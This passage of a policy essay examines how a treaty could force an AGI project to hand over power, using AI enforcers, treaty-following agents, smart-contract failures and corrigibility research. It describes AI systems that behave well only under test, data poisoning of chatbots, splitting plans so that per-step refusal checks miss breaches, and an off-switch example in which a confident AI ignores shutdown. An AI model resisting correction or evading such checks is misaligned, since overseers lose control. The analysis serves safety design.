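*An obsolete trigger.* The draft defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Suppose that by 2032 the project's systems do research, run companies and plan wars better than anyone, but a human plumber still costs less than a robot. An expert committee could honestly find that AGI hasn't arrived. The five-year clock wouldn't start, and the project could continue until 2045. The redraft fails this test because the other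 members would want to change the definition but couldn't reach two-thirds without the United States, which gains from leaving it alone.

A stale definition should lapse without anyone having to repeal it. The members could be required to renew it every three years by the vote in paragraph 2, with the five-year clock starting if they don't. The United States could then no longer keep the old test just by blocking its repeal, and would need the others' agreement to renew it. Four founding members could refuse to renew a good definition, but that would only start the five-year clock, which leaves time to prepare. The renewal rule would also need the protection of paragraph 3, or the members might bargain it away as the members of the nuclear treaty did in 1995.

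Suppose a whistleblower reveals, three months before the handover date, that the company building the project's AI has captured the assembly due to take over. Under Forethought's draft, the only remedy is an amendment, and the company's home government may prefer to leave things as they are. Under the redraft, three founding members take the evidence to the panel, control passes to the reserve recipient, and the project still gives up power on the scheduled date. If the panel is wrong, the world gets its second choice of recipient, which is less bad than the project keeping power.

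The reserve needs trained staff and its own money before anyone has to use it. Sharma recommends that AI companies work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch, so that they can afford to use their own safeguards. Treaty members should budget for the reserve in the same way. The clause also fails if the company has captured the panel or the reserve. A different body should appoint each, and none should take advice from the project's AI.

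*A false emergency.* Three weeks before the handover, the project reports that hackers have broken into the recipient's network and will steal the weights if they arrive. Its evidence is a set of logs that only its own AI can interpret. The United States and two allies ask for a suspension. The panel can't check the logs, so it refuses. If the report was false, the redraft has worked, but if it was true, the redraft has sent the weights to a network that hackers control.

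Separating the weights from the authority over them would reduce this risk. The recipient can take over decisions about what the systems do, and whether anyone trains new ones, without receiving the weights. The panel could then delay moving the weights on weaker evidence, because authority would still pass on schedule. Forethought's plan to split the encrypted weights among the founding members makes this easier, because unlocking them takes six of the nine. A holder would gain little by inventing a leak. But its engineers would still run the systems day to day, so there would need to be some way to confirm that they were following the recipient's orders.

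The limits on suspension create a different risk when the emergency is real. The suspensions always total less than a year. If a war or an epidemic lasted longer, the members would have to vote to postpone the date, and two founding members could block that by voting no.

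## Putting software or AI in charge of enforcement

Even well-drafted terms need somebody to carry them out, and on the due date the holder's own staff will be running the systems they are supposed to give up. With an AI enforcer, the staff would no longer decide whether to give them up. No AI has enforced a treaty yet, but simpler software has enforced financial agreements since the mid-2010s, sometimes with expensive results.

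### How it would work

The parties would start with a text, a note of what each clause is for, and agreed answers to a long list of sample cases. They would train AI systems to refuse orders that breach the text, and every party would test the systems for hidden loyalties as well as honest mistakes. The holder would then have to use only these systems for the work its power depends on, such as running data centres, building weapons and training new models. Inspectors could compare a digital fingerprint of the running model with that of the approved one. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) suggests chips that run an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks on its own, only if a certifying body has approved it, much as Apple controls which apps an iPhone will install.

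On the due date, the systems would stop taking the holder's orders and start taking the recipient's. Most of the handover would consist of refusing the holder's orders, which is easier to specify and test than a broad goal such as bringing about a fair transfer.

The holder would want to switch off a separate system that enforced the terms by monitoring its other systems. But if the systems that do the holder's work also enforce the terms, switching them off would leave the holder without a workforce. The holder could still try to train a new workforce in secret, so the enforcer also has to control the training of new models and the chips that training needs.

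### Terms that could last for millions of years

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve a detailed specification of almost any goal and to build institutions that pursue it for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. They leave open how likely this is.

The argument starts with the claim that an AI could preserve an institution's intentions better than writing can. Writing records only a little of what people thought, so nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they had never heard of. An AI could spend a long time discussing difficult cases with an institution's founders, and later generations could consult an exact copy of it. Keeping several copies also protects the data against decay. If each of three stored copies of a digit has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of an error, a majority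 vote is wrong about three times in a million. With five copies, it is wrong about once in a hundred million. Keeping the copies in different places protects them from fires and earthquakes.

The institution then has to act on what it has stored. Human officials have desires of their own, and many governments have fallen because their soldiers changed sides. AI systems could do those jobs without the same conflict of interest, but they would have to keep learning about the world, and learning might change their goals. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests starting a fresh copy of the original AI for each hard question and giving it only the information it needs to answer. Several copies could receive the facts in different orders and then debate, in case the order affected their answers. Other systems would keep testing the AIs that do the daily work and reset them often.

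Finnveden and his co-authors are confident about storage and about a dominant institution's ability to defend itself. They are less sure about preventing every kind of drift and about alignment, the unsolved problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. They think an easier version of alignment would be enough, because the AI would only need to be about as capable as a person and the institution could use slow, expensive checks. They also suggest that rivals could jointly design an AI to pursue a compromise between them, and give the AI the military power to enforce that compromise.

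A handover might need an enforcer for only ten years, so drafters can ignore the most speculative parts of this argument. The bigger concern is that methods for preventing drift can also prevent learning. Suppose that by the due date most people have concluded that digital minds deserve a vote. A fresh copy of the enforcer that knows only what the drafters thought at signing might treat this conclusion as a corruption of the original terms. The paper acknowledges that an institution determined to avoid drift could refuse to hear certain arguments, or even halt philosophical and technological progress. It sees more merit in an institution that resists every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes. In a treaty, the approved source is the amendment rule, so the parties should train and test the enforcer on that rule as carefully as on the duty to leave.

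### Agents that obey unless a treaty forbids it

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes an approach that governments could try sooner, in which AI agents would carry out a state's instructions but refuse to breach a designated treaty. The idea extends the work of O'Keefe et al., who want AI agents to obey domestic law in the same way. Without such a limit, an agent might breach a treaty whenever it judged that this would help its government. Other states couldn't tell whether anyone had ordered the breach, so even an honest government would struggle to prove its good faith.

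Before accepting a goal or taking a step, the agent would check whether doing so raised a question under the treaty. If it did, the agent would find the relevant clause and list its plausible meanings. It could consult related law and the rulings of any tribunal the treaty had set up if the text was unclear. It would then estimate the chance that the action was a breach, and refuse if that chance exceeded the risk the parties had agreed to accept. Doing this for every small step would be slow, so agents could rely on quick judgement in routine cases and reuse earlier agents' reasoning.

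Drafters who set a level of acceptable risk for each step can still allow a plan that will probably involve a breach. Suppose agents may take any step that has less than a 5% chance of being a breach, and the holder divides a plan into twenty steps with a 4% chance each. If the chances are independent, the plan has a 56% chance of containing at least one breach, yet no agent refuses. Maas and Olasunkanmi raise a similar problem with teams, where each agent may find its own part lawful even though the whole plan is not. The terms should therefore require agents to assess the whole plan, and to refuse if the holder won't disclose it.

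By default, AI agents would interpret a treaty under the rules of the Vienna Convention, which call for good faith, the ordinary meaning of the words, their context, and the treaty's object and purpose. They would also look at how the parties have applied the treaty since signing it, and somebody could tamper with that evidence. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite studies of the Pravda network, a set of websites and social media accounts that published as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence chatbots. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. A power holder with the best AI in the world could fill the record with false evidence that everyone had accepted a later handover date.

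The parties could instead write their own rules of interpretation and appoint a tribunal, which could rule on hypothetical cases before real ones arose. A human authority would then decide what the terms mean, and the agents would not be permanently tied to one text. But a tribunal can drift from what the parties agreed, and others would have strong reasons to capture it. O'Keefe et al. worry that a single judge might be able to change how every law-following AI behaves, and suggest having a randomly chosen panel settle such disputes.

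Governments may also want agents that choose whichever defensible reading of the terms best suits their own side. In most treaties that may cause only small differences, but in a handover the reading that best suits the holder of power will usually be the one that lets it stay. The parties should therefore train the agents together and reward them for the reading a neutral judge would reach.

When Maas and Olasunkanmi wrote, they thought AI agents were still too unreliable for the job. Legal skill was already less of an obstacle than it had been. AI-written briefs entered anonymously in the 2025 Jessup competition, an international law contest for students, earned average to superior marks, although judges found the analysis weaker than the organisation. Other problems would remain even with more skilful models. An agent's written reasoning may not show why it reached its decision. It may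 behave well only when it detects signs of a test, and a highly skilled legal reasoner could justify a breach so well that no person would spot the flaw. Each government would also have to verify, with every new generation of models, that the others were running the approved agents.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that the proposal takes too little account of the fact that these models are probabilistic. An agent that judged correctly 99.99% of the time would still make about a hundred mistakes in a million decisions. Most treaties could survive that, but a single mistaken transfer of the weights might be impossible to undo. The parties could require many copies of the agent to agree before a transfer, though copies of one model will tend to share mistakes that come from its training.

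### When software kept to the letter

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of computers keep synchronized. Once it is running, no single person can normally stop it or reverse what it has done. Three failures on Ethereum, the best-known network for such programs, show what can happen when nobody can intervene.

The DAO, an investment fund with no managers, raised more than $150 million in May 2016 (Morris, 2016, *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*). Members voted on what to invest in, and the fund's terms gave its code priority over any plain-English description of it. A member could leave and take a share of the money, but the program paid out before it reduced the member's balance. Fortune (2026) compares this to a cash machine that allows repeated withdrawals because it hasn't updated the account. On 17 June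 somebody used the flaw to take about a third of the fund, 3.6 million ether (Ethereum's currency) worth between $50 million and $60 million. The developers knew about the flaw by 12 June but hadn't fixed it, according to the security company WithSecure (2016).

An anonymous letter, supposedly from the attacker, argued that taking the money was legitimate because the code allowed it, which was hard to answer under the fund's own terms. The program held the money for about four weeks before the attacker could spend it, which gave others time to respond. No authority could simply return the money, but friendly hackers, the "Robin Hood" group, tried to take it back (Fortune, 2016). On 20 July, most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers switched to software that rewrote the ledger. According to *Hard Fork Completed*, by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2016), the change moved about 12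 million ether into a refund program, and roughly 85% of miners, the operators who added entries to the ledger, took part. Some people who objected kept the old ledger running as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker still had the money.

The next year, a mistake locked people out of their money, and nobody restored their access. Parity Technologies made wallets that needed several people's signatures to release money, and hundreds of these wallets relied on one shared program. After a theft in July 2017, Parity replaced the program but failed to set an owner for the new copy. On 6 November a user took ownership of it and then deleted it, apparently by accident. This froze 587 wallets containing about 514,000 ether, then worth some $150 million. In August, a contributor had suggested a change that would have prevented this, but Parity hadn't yet made it.

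The owners were still entitled to their money, but releasing it required changing Ethereum itself again. In an informal vote in April 2018, weighted by ether, about 55% of the vote was against this and 39% was in favour. The money has stayed frozen. The DAO rescue had involved about a seventh of all the ether in existence, while the Parity wallets held about half of one per cent. Ethereum had no rule about when to override a contract, so the result depended on how many people had lost money and how much sympathy they received.

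Compound, a lending service on the same network, did have an amendment rule, under which holders of its COMP token voted on changes to the program. At the end of September 2021, an update they had approved began giving some users far too many tokens, which put about 280,000 tokens, worth some $80 million, at risk. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, explained that nobody could stop the payments, because every change had to go through a seven-day process of review, voting and waiting. A small group could pause new loans in an emergency, but not these payments. Before the repair took effect, somebody triggered a routine function that sent the faulty program about 200,000 more tokens. Leshner asked users to return the money, and some did.

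The delay was useful because it gave users time to notice a hostile proposal. Beanstalk, another Ethereum project, had an emergency procedure that let a two-thirds majority act after one day. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion for a few seconds, acquired enough votes to use the procedure, and cost the project about $182 million. Compound would have been safer if it had kept the delay for rule changes but had a quick way to pause payments. An AI enforcer also needs a quick way to pause and a slow way to change its terms, because anyone who can rewrite the terms quickly can also cancel the handover quickly.

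These programs couldn't take into account what people had meant, so they are a poor guide to how well an AI would understand its terms. They are more useful for judging whether mistakes could be fixed afterwards. People outside the DAO contract could override it because they controlled the computers it ran on. If an AI enforcer had more military power than anyone else and controlled its own data centres, nobody could override it that way.

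### What a reliable enforcer takes away

Software or AI that enforced rules reliably would stop courts, officials and ordinary people from bending bad ones, as they have often done. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house could carry the death penalty, and juries often valued the stolen goods at 39. In 1851 a crowd in Boston rescued Shadrach Minkins, who had escaped from slavery, from a courtroom, and juries failed to convict anyone for it. Cyprus, Honduras and Portugal all got round clauses that their constitutions had put beyond amendment.

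O'Keefe et al. accept that some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to evolve, and that AI agents probably shouldn't follow every law perfectly. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, add that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. Automatic compliance could also give rarely enforced rules effects that legislators never intended. Treaties contain many such rules. Diplomats might promise that the project will consult every member before "any significant decision", expecting nobody to insist on it. An AI enforcer might then stop the project's work several times a day until all nine member governments had replied. Drafters should therefore assume that every clause will be enforced in full, and delete any they would not want enforced that way.

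But disobedience can also help the holder, if its staff are willing to break the terms for it. O'Keefe et al. call the chance that some staff will refuse a significant safeguard against tyranny, and fear that AI "henchmen", loyal only to their principals, would weaken it. Once AI does most of the holder's work, this safeguard will be weak with or without a treaty. The choice will then be between AI that obeys the terms and AI that obeys the holder, and if the AI obeys the holder, only the holder can depart from the terms.

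Where people still do much of the work, whether perfect enforcement is better depends on whether they disobey for good reasons. In the earlier worked example, the terms are bad with probability 0.2, a bad handover is a loss of 60, and cancelling a good one is a loss of 100. The expected loss under perfect enforcement is then 12. If the staff block a share a of bad handovers and a share b of good ones, the expected loss is 12(1 − a) + 80b, so their disobedience helps only if a is more than 6.7 times b. Staff who stopped half of all bad handovers would have to stop fewer than 7.5% of good ones, even though many of them would lose their jobs or influence when the holder left. If the terms were bad with probability 0.4, a would need to be only 2.5 times b. Drafters therefore lose more by making disobedience impossible when they are less confident in their terms.

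### Reading a clause for its purpose

Supporters of AI enforcement can reply that an AI, unlike The DAO's program, can understand what a clause is for. Suppose a treaty turns the project into a caretaker after the due date and includes this clause: "The project shall not train any AI system more capable than those it is already running." Three situations test it.

| Situation | By the letter | By the purpose |
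|---|---|---|
| Repairing a security flaw in hospital systems means retraining them, which would make them slightly more capable | Forbidden | Allowed |
| The project links a million copies of an old model into a team far more capable than any one of them | Allowed | Forbidden |
| The project says it needs a stronger model because a hostile country is about to build one | Forbidden | Depends on which purpose |

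In the first two situations, reading the clause for its purpose gives the better answer. The clause is supposed to stop the caretaker from extending its lead, so it should allow a small repair but not a team of a million. In the third, the caretaker can point out that the treaty's preamble also promises to protect the world from dangerous AI. An enforcer that accepts this argument lets the caretaker escape the limit, and the caretaker will have very capable AI systems looking for such arguments.

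A clause may also have no single purpose. Some governments might have accepted this one to weaken the project and others to slow AI down everywhere, and they may have agreed on the wording because it let them avoid deciding which purpose it served. The 2025 workshop left open whether a law-following AI should interpret laws by their text or by their purpose. Maas and Olasunkanmi recommend stating a treaty's aims clearly, because an agent that sees only a list of limits may find ways around them. Drafters who list several aims also need to rank them.

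One compromise is to let the enforcer rely on the treaty's purpose only to restrict the holder. The enforcer could forbid something the treaty's wording allows, such as the team of copies, but only an outside panel could permit something the wording forbids. The hospitals would then have to wait for the panel, and patients might suffer if it was slow. But the holder would gain nothing by persuading the enforcer alone that an exception served the treaty's purpose.

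### Who may correct the enforcer

If the terms are wrong or the training has gone badly, somebody needs to be able to correct the enforcer. But if the holder can do so, it can train away the refusals a week before the handover is due. If nobody can, a training mistake may become permanent in the most powerful systems in the world.

AI safety researchers have worked on a version of this problem since well before AI could enforce anything. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong called an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Most goals give an AI a reason not to cooperate, because it is less likely to achieve its goal if somebody switches it off or changes the goal. Under the paper's criteria, a corrigible AI accepts shutdown, doesn't deceive or manipulate its operators, helps keep safety measures working,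 and passes these traits on to any system it builds.

The paper tests some ideas on a simple case, an AI with a shutdown button. The AI pursues an ordinary goal until someone presses the button, and then its goal is to shut down. If it expects to score higher with the button pressed, it has a reason to get someone to press it. If it expects to score lower, it has a reason to stop them. Its designers can adjust the scores so that it gains nothing either way, but then it has no reason to keep the button working or to build one into its successors. Soares and his co-authors concluded that the problem was still open.

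An enforcer whose goal is to make the handover happen would have a strong reason to resist retraining, which would threaten that goal, and it might even gather resources to protect itself. An enforcer that only refuses to take part in a breach has less reason to resist, which is another argument for terms that consist mostly of refusals.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, found that an AI can have a reason to let people switch it off if it is unsure what they want. Suppose the AI thinks an action has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Letting a person decide is worth 6 if that person always judges correctly, and 3 if they are wrong 30% of the time. In this example, the AI does better by deferring only if the person's chance of error is below its own 40%. An AI that is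 99% sure the action is good will overrule a person who is right 95% of the time. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) showed that an AI with a mistaken model of what people want could ignore an order to shut down.

In a handover, the person able to switch off the enforcer would be the holder of power, who has a reason to do so whether the handover is good or bad. An enforcer that reasoned as in the off-switch example would therefore learn to ignore the holder's attempts to switch it off. That would be right if the enforcer had understood its terms correctly, but very dangerous if it were confident and wrong.

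Developers haven't been trying to build an AI that resists its maker. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, puts a very high priority on not undermining human oversight of AI. It allows Claude to disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but not to lie, sabotage work or escape in order to avoid correction. The stated reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it. The constitution also tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

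An AI that followed both instructions would refuse to help a holder stay past the due date, but it would not resist engineers retraining it. On its own, this is a weak lock, because the holder could have the AI retrained. The refusal would still delay the holder, and inspectors could watch the engineers and computers used for retraining. The parties can strengthen the lock without making the AI less safe by leaving it willing to accept correction but taking the means of correcting it away from the holder.

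### Several keys, or a mandate that ends

Correcting the enforcer could require several parties to act together. Suppose seven parties each hold a digital key, and the project's chips run only models that five of them have signed. The holder then can't change the enforcer alone, and the enforcer never has to resist anyone's attempt to change it. Any two parties might be able to pause it for two weeks, which Compound's users would have welcomed. The pause would also have to stop the holder's other advanced systems, or the holder could gain by having the enforcer paused. Hospitals and power grids would need a basic service that kept running, so that no two parties could blackmail others by threatening a pause.

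This arrangement depends on the key holders staying independent as the power holder grows stronger. If each key holder has a 15% chance of giving in to bribes or threats, independently of the others, the chance that at least five give in is about 0.1%. If the power holder's growing strength raises each one's chance to 50%, the chance that at least five give in rises to 23%. Key holders can also agree to drop a duty that protects somebody else, as Microsoft and OpenAI did when they removed the AGI test from their contract. The weakest recipients should therefore have their own keys, and changes to the duty to leave should need their consent.

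Ending an enforcement mandate takes less agreement if it expires automatically, because nobody has to vote to end it. *AGI and Lock-in* allows for institutions whose own values determine when they stop, so long-lasting enforcement isn't inevitable even if it becomes possible. But if the mandate expires on a fixed date before the transfer is complete, the holder can keep power by waiting for that date. The countdown to expiry should instead start when the recipients have taken control and last perhaps two years, during which the enforcer stops the former holder from returning to power. After that, the recipients would decide what their AI should enforce. The treaty would also need a reserve recipient in case the first can't take control, because otherwise the transfer might never be complete and the mandate would never end.

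The parties' signatures could expire, so that the chips would stop running the enforcer unless the parties signed again. The parties shouldn't rely on the enforcer to retire voluntarily, because that would require it to be corrigible.

Joint correction and expiry deal with different failures. An expiry date could have released the money in the Parity wallets, whose owners could neither make the repair nor persuade others to make it. It wouldn't have helped Compound, which needed somebody to stop the payments within hours. Joint correction suits errors that the parties notice and agree on, while expiry also covers those they can't agree on, but only after a wait. A treaty could use both, and the parties should practise correcting errors. Once a year, they could plant a harmless error in a test copy of the enforcer and time how long they take to find it, agree on a repair and sign the new version.
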